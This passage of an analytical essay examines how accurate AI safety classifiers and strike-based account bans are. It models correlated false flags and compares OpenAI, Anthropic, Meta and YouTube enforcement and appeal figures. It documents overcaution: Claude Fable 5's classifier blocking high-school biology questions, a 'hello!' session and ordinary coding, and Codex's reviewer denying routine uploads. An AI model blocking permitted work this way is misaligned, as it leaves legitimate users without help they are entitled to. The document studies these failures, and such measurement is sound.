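The biology figures come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), and OpenAI repeated them a month later in its GPT-5 card without retesting the monitor. The March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes the same two-stage cyber monitor but gives neither its recall nor its precision. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI resumed publishing recall but not precision, and recall alone cannot show how much of the tenfold increase in blocked cyber activity fell on harmless work.

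Three in four of the model responses that the cyber monitor flagged in testing were acceptable, but OpenAI built the test set to be hard. It included borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use, which lower precision, and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, which lower recall. Cybersecurity experts labelled each example by hand.

This test differs from ordinary traffic in two ways that affect precision in opposite ways. Violations were far more common in the test than in real use, which raises precision. OpenAI doesn't give the proportion, but its figures imply that violations made up at most 43% of the test prompts and 26% of the responses. Above those limits, the monitor would have had to flag more harmless examples than the test contained. The harmless examples were also much harder to classify than ordinary requests, which lowers precision. If a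 fifth of the test prompts were violations, the monitor wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones, a rate that would make any product unusable on everyday requests. *Evaluating Deception* also warns about difficult benign cases, and says that precision should be calculated from the error rate on the deployment's own traffic. Without that rate and the base rate of violations, the 37% precision cannot be converted into an estimate for ordinary users. It may be closer to the truth for security professionals, whose normal work resembles the borderline cases.

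A correct flag also doesn't mean that the user is abusive. OpenAI counted a flag as correct if the content was high-risk dual use. Penetration testers, who are hired to attack a client's systems with permission, routinely produce such content. OpenAI said it expected its monitors to flag some important and valuable uses. So even a monitor that never mislabelled anything could lead to penalties for people who did nothing wrong.

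OpenAI explains in its cards that precision is low because it chose to put safety first and optimise for recall, "catching as many dangerous interactions as possible". This is reasonable for a decision about one request, because a missed request might help someone make a weapon, while a false alarm denies an ordinary user an answer.

The reasoning is much weaker for strikes. A false alarm that counts towards a ban does more harm than a refused answer, and an account rule needs less recall because a persistent abuser gives the classifier many chances. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that it is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer of its defences. Suppose the invented operator used a stricter threshold for strikes than for blocks, which halved the flag rate on abusive accounts to 2.5% and cut the false-positive rate to 0.01%. At 1,000 requests each, three strikes would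 still catch practically every abusive account, and the number of innocent people banned would fall from 14,300 to about 155. The share of deserved bans would rise from 6.5% to 87%. The recall a real classifier would lose for such a gain would have to be measured, but the operator can set separate thresholds for blocks and strikes.

Research in another field supports this. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI tools that look for invented references in academic papers. The most aggressive models caught at least 89% of invented references, but if 2% of references were invented, fewer than 3% of those models' flags would be correct. The study concluded that the ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate determines precision, which favours conservative tools when violations are rare.

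Small tests can also make a classifier look much safer than the evidence supports. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), addressed this by calculating precision from the pessimistic ends of its confidence intervals. If a classifier flags none of 1,000 harmless test requests, its measured precision is 100%, but the same type of 95% interval allows a true false-positive rate of up to 0.38%. At that rate, about 1.3% of flags in the invented service would be correct. An operator would need about 7,700 harmless requests with no false flag to rule out a rate above 0.05%.

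### Meta's removal errors

In January 2025, when Meta announced looser moderation, it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. It has since published measurements of the precision of its actual enforcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave around 91% on Facebook and around 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

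About one removal in ten was therefore still wrong, which is at the low end of the January estimate. Meta had changed its enforcement in the meantime, so this doesn't show that the estimate was too pessimistic.

Meta measures precision by having people label a sample of the content it has acted on as violating or not. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label an item, with a third to break ties, and that the measure covers most enforcement actions but not all. Meta counts a removal as correct if it followed Meta's policy, even if the policy is questionable. The result is an average over all kinds of violation, so precision could be far lower for a policy against something very rare without changing the total much. The figure can also change from week to week. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of false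 positives in late 2025.

Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures are true and describe the same mistakes. At a rate of 0.1%, there would be 100 million wrongful removals in 100 billion posts.

Meta gives only that upper limit, but suppose its true error rate were 0.05%, the same as in the invented service. If one removal in ten were wrong, correct removals would make up 0.45% of posts, so at least one post in about 220 would break the rules, compared with one request in 16,000 in the example. That higher base rate would explain why Meta's precision is about ten times as high. The precision of Meta's account bans can't be calculated from the error rate or precision for posts alone. A person who posts constantly can collect several mistaken removals, so the share of bans that are wrongful could be much higher or lower than one in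 ten.

### What several signals must add

Defenders of these systems can reply that no serious company bans people by counting flags alone. OpenAI's cards support this: the company weighs potential harm and apparent intent before it penalises a Codex account, and under the GPT-5.4 card a certain number of flags leads to deeper analysis. In such a system, flags only select accounts for review, and 6.5% is the share of those selected accounts that are really abusive. This is a good reply, and the odds form of Bayes' rule shows how well the review must then separate abusive accounts from innocent ones.

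At 1,000 requests per account, the odds that an account with three strikes is abusive are about 1 to 14. For 90% of bans to be deserved, the odds must rise to 9 to 1, which requires additional evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 130. A further check that confirms 90% of the abusive accounts could wrongly confirm no more than 0.7% of the innocent ones. At 10,000 requests per account, the ratio would have to be about 7,900, and the check could wrongly confirm only one innocent account in 8,700. No plausible review is that accurate, so for very heavy users the company has to improve the strike count.

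Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code has a second stage that rechecks the actions its first stage blocks. Judging by the published error rates, it upholds about 89% of the correct blocks and 5% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 19. An equally accurate check on accounts would raise the share of bans that are deserved from 6.5% to 57% at 1,000 requests, and from 0.1% to 2% at 10,000. Anthropic tested the second stage on an agent's actions, with only 52 dangerous cases, so a check on accounts could do better or worse.

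These calculations depend on the check's error rate among accounts that already have three flags, which may be far higher than its error rate among all customers. Suppose a second classifier wrongly confirms 1% of innocent accounts picked at random. If its error rate were the same on the flagged accounts, it would raise precision at 1,000 requests to 86%. But the innocent accounts in the queue were flagged because something about their requests looked suspicious, and a classifier trained on similar examples will probably flag the same things. If it wrongly confirms 30% of those accounts, precision reaches only 17%.

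Extra signals protect innocent users if the company acts only when the signals agree. But if any one of several classifiers can add a strike, each new classifier brings its own false positives, and precision can fall.

The most useful signals are those that innocent users rarely produce, even if they use the service heavily or ask about sensitive subjects. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 card that it looks for signs that a developer is trying to get around its safeguards. A chemist may ask fifty borderline questions but has little reason to disguise them, so evidence of disguise could carry a high likelihood ratio. Other signals on OpenAI's list seem weaker. For example, it may act on "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes", but honest research also tends to move from general questions to specific, technical ones. OpenAI does not publish how many flagged accounts its further analysis clears,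 so outsiders cannot tell whether that analysis reaches a likelihood ratio near 130.

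## Why false flags fall on the same people

The calculations so far used the same false-positive rate for every innocent customer, so only heavy use could put a customer at serious risk. Real classifiers make far more mistakes on some people's ordinary work than on others'. A toxicologist who sends 100 requests a month may be more likely to be wrongly banned than a novelist who sends 10,000.

### Two groups with one average

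Suppose the invented service still has an average false-positive rate of 0.05%, but 99% of its innocent customers have a rate of 0.01% and the other 1% have a rate of 4.01%. Over 1,000 requests, a customer in the large group gets an average of 0.1 false flags, and a customer in the small group gets about 40. The small group receives about 80% of all the false flags.

The table shows how many of a million innocent accounts a three-flag limit would ban if they all sent the same number of requests.

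| Requests per account | Everyone at 0.05% | 99% at 0.01%, 1% at 4.01% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 20 | 7,700 |
| 1,000 | 14,300 | 10,200 |
| 10,000 | 875,000 | 89,500 |

At 100 requests, uneven rates cause almost 400 times as many wrongful bans as a uniform rate with the same average, and nearly all of them fall on the small group. At 10,000 requests, uneven rates cause 90% fewer wrongful bans, because most customers have a fifth of the average rate. An operator who used only the average would overestimate the risk to most heavy users and miss nearly all the risk to light users.

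Uneven flag rates also make a ban weaker evidence of abuse. With equal rates, 98% of the bans at 100 requests were deserved. With uneven rates, the same rule bans about 880 abusive accounts and 7,700 innocent ones, so only 10% of the bans are deserved. The small group's flag rate of 4% is too close to the abusers' 5%. Over 1,000 requests, an abuser collects about 50 flags and an innocent specialist about 40. Raising the limit to 45 flags would spare everyone in the large group, but it would still ban more than 2,000 of the specialists and miss about 200 of the 1,000 abusers.

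With equal rates, a customer who has just received a false flag has the usual 0.05% chance of another on the next request. With uneven rates, that chance is 3.2%, or 64 times as high, because four out of five false flags go to customers in the small group.

### The beta-binomial model

Real customers don't fall into two neat groups. The beta-binomial model gives each customer a personal false-positive rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Given that personal rate, the customer's flags follow the ordinary binomial formula. Two quantities describe the result:

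average rate μ = a / (a + b)

correlation ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

The correlation ρ measures how strongly the outcomes of two requests from the same customer go together. At zero, everyone has the same rate. The chance that a customer gets no flag in n requests is a product of n terms:

P(no flag) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

Each term is the chance that the next request passes, given that all the earlier ones passed. The terms approach 1 because a customer with a long clean record probably has a low flag rate. For a customer with j flags in n requests, the chance of a flag on the next request is (a + j) / (a + b + n).

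With a = 0.05 and b = 99.95, the average is 0.05% and the correlation is about 1%. A new customer starts with a 0.05% chance of a flag on each request. If the classifier flags one of the customer's first ten requests, the chance for the next rises to 0.95%. If it flags none of the first 1,000, the chance drops to 0.0045%. These estimates change because the record gives better information about how the classifier treats the customer's work, not because the customer has changed.

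With these values, a three-flag limit bans 5.4% of innocent customers within 1,000 requests, almost four times the 1.4% under equal rates. Yet only 11% receive any flag, compared with 39% under equal rates. Nearly half of those who receive one false flag go on to receive three, while fewer than 4% would under equal rates.

An operator can estimate ρ from its own logs by comparing how much flag counts vary between accounts with their average. The variance of the count is:

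variance = n × μ × (1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If accounts each send 1,000 requests and have equal false-positive rates, the average and variance of false flags per account are both about 0.5. With a correlation of 1%, the variance is about 5.4. Real abusers also increase the variance, so the operator would first have to exclude them by carefully reviewing the accounts with the most flags.

### Ten years of mammograms

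False positives accumulate in medical screening. Many healthy women have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every year or two, and radiologists call some of them back for further tests that find no cancer. In *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Recall or Biopsy Recommendation After 10 Years of Screening Mammography* (2011), Hubbard and colleagues studied about 170,000 American women who were first screened between the ages of 40 and 59. Radiologists wrongly recalled 16.3% of them after the first mammogram and 9.6% after each later one. The researchers estimated that over ten years, 61.3% of women screened annually would have at least one false recall, compared with 41.6% of women screened every two years.

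If each mammogram were an independent draw at those rates, the figures would be 66% and 44%, so assuming independence slightly overstates the number of women affected. A beta-binomial model with a constant rate of 10.3% and a correlation of 3% reproduces the 61%. The fit is rough because recall rates change with age and the researchers had to adjust for women who stopped attending.

A correlation of 3% hardly matters over ten mammograms, where the factor in square brackets in the variance formula is 1.27. Over 1,000 requests, the same correlation makes that factor 31. Assuming that results are independent therefore does little harm in a screening programme but can be badly wrong for a customer of an AI service.

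Hubbard and colleagues also found that having earlier mammograms for comparison halved the odds of a false recall. A request classifier could use a customer's history in the same way. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "factoring in a range of account trust signals" as part of the company's work to block fewer legitimate requests, but does not list the signals. A long clean record would help innocent customers, but if earlier false flags lowered an account's trust, more of the errors would fall on the same customers.

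### Claude Fable 5 at launch

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, flagged requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If a session has 20 exchanges and the errors are independent, that is no more than about 0.26% of exchanges.

Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported a very different experience one day later. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, had written in a Claude Code bug report that Fable 5 fell back to Opus on the first turn of "essentially every session" on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". According to *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post from Hyrax, a company that sells code review, he documented this in six consecutive sessions.

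At 0.26% per exchange, the chance of a fallback on six first turns in a row is about one in 3.5 quadrillion. At 5% per session, the chance that all six sessions contain a fallback is one in 64 million. Famulare's account clearly didn't have the average rate. If 4% of users had a fallback in every session and the other 96% had one in every hundred sessions, the average would still be just under 5%. Anthropic did not publish how fallbacks were distributed across users, and it did not immediately respond when Claburn asked it to quantify refusals.

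Famulare reported fallbacks but did not mention a warning or a ban. Anthropic has not said whether fallbacks count against an account. If they did, a three-strikes rule would have penalized him within three sessions.

### Work that resembles a forbidden topic

Many of these fallbacks were a foreseeable result of Anthropic's design. Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it could not yet separate dangerous research from ordinary questions reliably enough. It knew that this would burden people who asked about biology.

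An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows that the rate of false flags varied sharply by subject. The tester used Claude Code to send Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
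| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, but Fable 5's classifier blocked 36% of them, including one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases can coexist in a chemical mixture. That overall rate mostly reflects the tester's choice of subjects. The classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, so a biology student would have had every question blocked and a philosophy student none. Because the samples are small, the true rate could still be as low as 80% for high-school biology and as high as 8% for the other three subjects combined.

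Professional testers found the same pattern. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, had a refusal rate of about 35%. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. But the anonymous tester saw no blocks on computer security, perhaps because that tester's exam questions only test knowledge of concepts and Anthropic built its cyber classifiers to stop offensive tasks. If so, the classifiers could flag a penetration tester repeatedly and never flag a lecturer in computer security.

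*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a developer's blog article, lists at least ten similar complaints that users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex filed between April and July 2026. They came largely from people who maintain servers or defend networks. Some users saw a notice that OpenAI had flagged their account for possible high-risk cyber activity, which suggests that these errors can reach an account's record. The author infers from the complaints that the classifier reacts to common technical words such as "token" and "payload" regardless of whose system the user is working on. The list cannot give an error rate because it leaves out users who had no trouble.

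A person's dialect or native language can have the same effect as their profession. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The models learned this bias from the people who labelled the training data. Labellers who were told what dialect a tweet was probably in marked fewer African American English tweets as offensive.

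Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, tested seven programs meant to recognise AI-written text. On 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, the programs wrongly labelled an average of 61.3% as AI-written, although they were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. Many such programs treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary.

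All seven programs wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all seven to wrongly flag three essays at most. Classifiers with a shared bias therefore tend to confirm each other's mistakes. These two studies concern other kinds of classifier, so their numbers don't carry over to the safeguards on AI models, but any classifier trained on examples can pick up a bias from them.

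### One passage, many flags

Text that set off a classifier once can set it off again on later turns, even if the user has changed the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that a user who returns to Fable after a fallback may be switched again because the original request is still in the conversation.

Sakai describes such a case in *Anthropic Was Right About One Thing*. Sakai runs a medical software company and was using Fable 5 to develop a diagnostic assistant. Partway through a long conversation, Sakai pasted in a question about a kidney infection from the Japanese medical licensing exam, and the model switched to Opus 4.8. Sakai selected Fable again, but the model switched again on the next turn, and this happened repeatedly. Sakai concedes that the interface does not show which component triggered the switches, but the pattern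 fits Anthropic's warning.

Repeated flags on one passage make bans more likely even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose a customer has 50 conversations of 20 turns a month, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of turns. A harmless passage that confuses the classifier is equally likely to come up at any turn, and the classifier then flags that turn and every later one in the conversation. Each such passage produces 10.5 flags on average, so the customer would run into one about every 21 months. Compared with independent flags at the same rate, the chance of at least one flag in a month falls from 39% to 4.6%. The chance of three or more, enough for a ban, rises from 1.4% to 4.2%, because almost every such passage produces at least three flags.

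Anthropic's apps reduce this problem somewhat. After a fallback, they stay on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so Fable's classifiers no longer check it. Developers who use the API have to set up fallbacks themselves, and a program that resends a refused request could be flagged several times in a few seconds.

### Text the user never wrote

Famulare had typed one harmless word, which could hardly have been the problem. According to Hyrax, he concluded that the classifier was reacting to fixed text that Claude Code sends with every request, including the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools and the names of any outside data sources the user has connected. One of his sources was called "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections". A biology classifier might treat a list of such names as the start of a discussion about epidemics.

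Anthropic has not confirmed this diagnosis, but the anonymous test gives it some support. The tester also used Claude Code, which adds its standard instructions to every question, and the classifier blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The standard instructions alone were not enough to trigger the classifier, so something particular to Famulare's setup probably triggered it.

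A strange web page that a classifier reads may cause one false flag and never come up again. But a connected database, stored memory or project file comes back in every session, so it can push one person's false-positive rate close to 100% even if they write nothing unusual. If a company connects the same database for 200 employees and each opens one session a day, a classifier that wrongly flags the database's name could produce 200 false flags on the first day. An operator that counts flags for the whole business account would see what looks like a sudden burst of misuse.

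Other people can also affect an account's record through shared text. Anyone who can edit a shared document or public code repository could accidentally or deliberately add a passage that triggers the classifier, and the flags would go on the accounts of people who opened it with an AI agent.

### Updates that affect everyone at once

A company can also raise the error rate for all its users at once by releasing a faulty update. OpenAI did so in July 2026 with Codex's automatic reviewer, a second model that approves or denies the agent's actions before they run. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, version 0.144.0, released on 9 July, gave the reviewer new instructions that made it treat ordinary uploads of code to a developer's own private repository as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions in version 0.144.2 on 13 July. The release note quoted in the article describes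 a rollback of a "prompting regression" but gives no error rate, so the number of developers affected is unknown.

The reviewer judges an agent's actions and makes no decisions about accounts. OpenAI says it interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten denials in the last 50 reviews. Developers therefore lost working time, but no source reports that they lost accounts.

A similar mistake in a classifier linked to strikes would do more damage. Suppose an update raised the invented service's false-positive rate from 0.05% to 1% for four days. A customer who spread 1,000 requests evenly over the month would send about 133 in those four days and could expect 1.3 false flags from them. The customer's chance of three or more flags that month would rise from 1.4% to 26%, and wrongful bans among a million such customers would rise from about 14,300 to 260,000. This kind of error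 is easier to notice than the others because flags rise sharply on a single date for all sorts of customers. An operator that records which classifier version issued each flag could then cancel the affected strikes together.

Companies sometimes knowingly accept a higher error rate when they update a classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cybersecurity classifier introduced on 1 July 2026. The US government had applied export controls to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic trained the classifier to block that technique. The classifier does so in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it would also flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

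The new classifier applied to all Fable 5 users, but it affected programmers most. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 solved 54.8% of tasks on Mercor's software-engineering benchmark after the update, about 10 percentage points fewer than in June, while its results on professional-services tasks barely moved. Mercor attributes the drop to blocked coding requests that Opus 4.8 answered instead.

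Error rates can also fall within days. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a journalist says he or she asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and was switched to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. A false-positive rate from one month, such as the 0.05% that Anthropic measured in December 2025, may therefore be a poor estimate of the next month's rate.

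### Who gained from the August retuning

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by 85%. To retrain it, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and generated new training data from the revised rules.

People with everyday questions gained most. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks for users interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms or studying biology, and expected doctors and nurses to get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still fell back when asked about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic wrote that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Virologists would have to wait for one of the verification programmes Anthropic was building for such work.

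A large average improvement can therefore leave the worst-affected people no better off. Suppose professional researchers received 10% of the biology fallbacks before the update and the update did nothing for them. If fallbacks fell by 85% overall, they would have fallen by 94% for everyone else, and the researchers' share of the remaining fallbacks would have risen to two-thirds.

The update also reached Anthropic's own apps and developer platform on 6 August, before it reached customers using Fable through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Two medical students with the same questions could have had very different error rates that week because their universities bought access from different companies. Anthropic's Opus 5 has no fallbacks for biology questions, but the more capable Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable's, so a toxicologist who upgrades may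 start to see fallbacks.

By September, Anthropic said its false-positive rates were lowest for biology, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and frontier AI development. That leaves cybersecurity as the category with the most errors, even after that month's update reduced interventions there. The low rate for biology presumably excludes the virologists whose legitimate questions Anthropic blocks on purpose.

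Lower rates may also partly reflect changes in who uses the product and how. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Sakai began to avoid medical topics for fear of another switch. If the people the classifier most often flags wrongly leave or stop asking about their own field, the average rate falls even if the classifier is no more accurate.

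## What enforcement records show

Several companies publish how many accounts they ban, how many bans people appeal and how many appeals succeed. These totals are the closest public check on the calculations above, but a weak one, because they mix bans that classifier errors may have caused with bans for many other reasons.

### Anthropic's bans since 2024

Anthropic posts its enforcement totals every six months on its Transparency Hub web page. The series starts with the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and the latest figures run to the end of June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). An overturn is an appeal that ends with the ban reversed.

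| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per ban | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.5% | 0.37% |

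In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the six months before and reversed about 25 times as many bans. The share of bans that people appealed barely changed, but the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled.

Anthropic gives no reason for either jump. Its detection may have become less accurate, its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or it may have started banning a different kind of account. A single faulty update could also have caught thousands of innocent people, who then appealed and won. The totals fit all of these explanations, but the difference matters to customers, because less accurate detection makes a wrongful ban more likely, while reviewers who admit mistakes more readily make one easier to undo.

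The overturns in a row may also not come from the appeals in that row, since someone who appeals in late June may not get a decision until July. If 100,000 of the latest appeals were still undecided when the period ended, the overturn rate among the decided ones would be 14%.

### From overturned appeals to wrongful bans

Roughly 96.5% of the latest bans went unchallenged, so the number of overturns depends on who appeals as well as on how many bans are wrong. Let w be the share of bans that are wrongful. Wrongly banned people appeal at a rate a, and reviewers reverse a share c of the bans those people appeal. Rightly banned people appeal at a rate b, and reviewers mistakenly reverse a share e of theirs. Then:

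overturns per ban = w × a × c + (1 − w) × b × e

Anthropic's figures give the left side, 0.37%, but none of the five quantities on the right. If reviewers never reinstate a rule-breaker, e is zero and w is 0.37% divided by a × c. The table shows how many of the 11.4 million bans would be wrongful in that case.

| Share of wrongly banned people who appeal | Reviewers reverse all their bans | Reviewers reverse half |
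|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 84,000 (0.7%) | 168,000 (1.5%) |
| 10% | 420,000 (3.7%) | 840,000 (7.4%) |
| 3.5% | 1.2 million (10.5%) | 2.4 million (21%) |

The 42,000 overturns are therefore compatible with 84,000 wrongful bans or with 2.4 million. Multiplying all the bans by the 10.5% overturn rate gives 1.2 million, but that is correct only if innocent people appeal as often as everyone else and reviewers make no mistakes. An innocent customer probably has more reason to appeal than a spammer who can open another account, which would make the true number lower than 1.2 million. Reviewers who miss wrongful bans would make it higher.

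The share of bans that were wrongful could be lower than the 0.37% that Anthropic reversed, because reviewers can mistakenly reinstate users who broke the rules. If they mistakenly reinstated 5% of the rule-breakers who appealed, only about 23,000 of the 42,000 reversals would have corrected errors, equal to 0.2% of bans. If they mistakenly reinstated 10.5%, there need not have been any wrongful bans.

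The figures can't rule out a very high share of wrongful bans either. In the invented service, about 94% of bans are wrongful at 1,000 requests per account. Anthropic's totals would fit even that share if innocent and guilty people appealed at the same rate and reviewers reversed only about one in nine of the wrongful bans they saw.

新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, described nine in ten of the people who appealed as coldly executed, as if every rejected appeal were an injustice. It also claimed that most of them were heavy users and developers who relied on Claude for work. The article had no data on how much anyone used Claude, and a reseller of stolen accounts has a good reason to appeal too. The claim is still plausible, because heavy users and developers have the most to lose, and if true, it would be relevant to whether small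 errors compound.

### What the total number of bans includes

Many of Anthropic's bans may be unrelated to what a user asked Claude. Anthropic (2025) listed violations of its Usage Policy as the only ground for a ban. Anthropic (2026) added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and of its Supported Region Policy, which limits where it offers its services. Either Anthropic was already banning accounts on the added grounds or the later totals count more kinds of ban, in which case the four rows of the table may not be comparable.

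The regional rule can remove customers who never received a flag. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the rule to organisations more than 50% owned by companies based in places such as China, wherever those organisations operate. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported in October that users had complained of losing their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. If Anthropic banned them under the regional rule, some of those bans could be wrong, for example if the customer had moved abroad years ago. But a request classifier's false-positive rate would not help predict these errors.

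One person can also account for many bans. Anthropic warned investors that some violators could return through replacement accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). An abuser who opens ten accounts can add ten bans, while an innocent customer usually adds one. The share of bans that are wrongful is therefore lower than the share of banned people who are innocent.

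According to the same filing, customers whose access Anthropic later limited or ended for breaking its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the banned accounts are not all throwaways. Anthropic decides who counts as a violator in that estimate, so it would include any paying customer restricted by mistake. Anthropic also said that it had expanded its detection in August and September, after the period covered by the latest enforcement figures.

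Facebook's records show how much the mix of reasons for bans can matter. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish moderation figures, and Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the reasons for terminating accounts and the results of complaints. The figures here are for the EU from January to June 2025.

| Reason for termination | Accounts terminated | Complaints | Accounts restored | Restored per complaint | Restored per termination |
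|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Account integrity | 106,327,442 | 2,840,573 | 556,764 | 19.6% | 0.5% |
| Fraud and deception | 320,008 | 118,244 | 42,888 | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| All others | 2,095,981 | 843,511 | 261,885 | 31.0% | 12.5% |
| Total | 108,743,431 | 3,802,328 | 861,537 | 22.7% | 0.8% |

People complained about 3.5% of all account terminations at Facebook, the same share as at Anthropic. They complained about fewer than 3% of terminations for account integrity but about 40% of the rest. Facebook restored 0.8% of all terminated accounts but 12.6% of those terminated for reasons other than account integrity.

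The account integrity category probably consists mostly of fake accounts, whose creators rarely complain. It may also include real people who repeatedly broke the rules, so excluding it does not leave only the accounts removed under a strike rule. Not every restored account was removed by mistake. Meta warns that some complaints and restorations concern accounts terminated in earlier periods, so the percentages compare overlapping groups.

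The overall share of bans that are wrongful can change with the number of fake accounts, even if the treatment of real users stays the same. Meta took action against 692 million fake accounts worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth (Meta, 2026). If the number of wrongly banned people had stayed constant, their share of those bans would have fallen by more than a third.

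YouTube also removes channels mostly for spam, misleading content or scams. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, these accounted for 87% of the 4,822,176 channels removed in one quarter, apparently the last of 2024. YouTube removes a channel after three strikes in 90 days, after one case of severe abuse, or if the channel exists only to break the rules. The category for three strikes under several different policies had 6,041 channels, about one in 800 of those removed.

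Channels with three strikes under a single policy are counted under that policy, so the full number of three-strike removals must be higher than 6,041. But even if all 6,041 had been wrongful, they would have added only 0.13 percentage points to the overall share of wrongful removals, so a strike rule's mistakes could easily go unnoticed in the total. Removals have grown since. Clownfish TV's *YouTube Blames ‘Southeast Asia’ Scammers for Purging Over 7 Million Accounts* reported 7,456,811 for the third quarter of 2025, 93% of them for spam.

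### Comparing overturn rates

The overturn rate partly avoids the problem of fake accounts, because their creators rarely appeal. It has a different weakness, which Facebook's figures for individual posts illustrate.

| Facebook posts removed in the EU, Jan–Jun 2025 | Cybersecurity | Hateful conduct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removed | 1,577,212 | 923,388 |
| Complaints | 41,393 | 197,216 |
| Restored | 38,730 | 22,804 |
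| Restored per complaint | 94% | 12% |
| Restored per removal | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The overturn rate, which is the share of challenged removals that Facebook reversed, was eight times as high for cybersecurity as for hateful conduct. Facebook reversed about the same share of all removals in both categories, but people challenged 21% of the hateful-conduct removals and only 2.6% of the cybersecurity removals. Facebook reversed nearly all of the cybersecurity removals that people challenged. Finding out whether the unchallenged ones were also wrong would require reviewing a sample of them.

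Users in the EU have won a much larger share of their appeals than Anthropic's customers, who won 10.5%. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems, a figure that covers posts as well as accounts. Anthropic's lower rate could mean that it bans more accurately than these platforms moderate, or that its reviewers find fewer of the mistakes.

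Companies also count appeals differently. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals in the EU in the second half of 2025, rejected 3,935 and classed 865 as duplicates. Its overturn rate is 42% if the duplicates are counted and 47% if they are excluded. Anthropic does not say whether its 398,000 appeals include repeat appeals from the same person.

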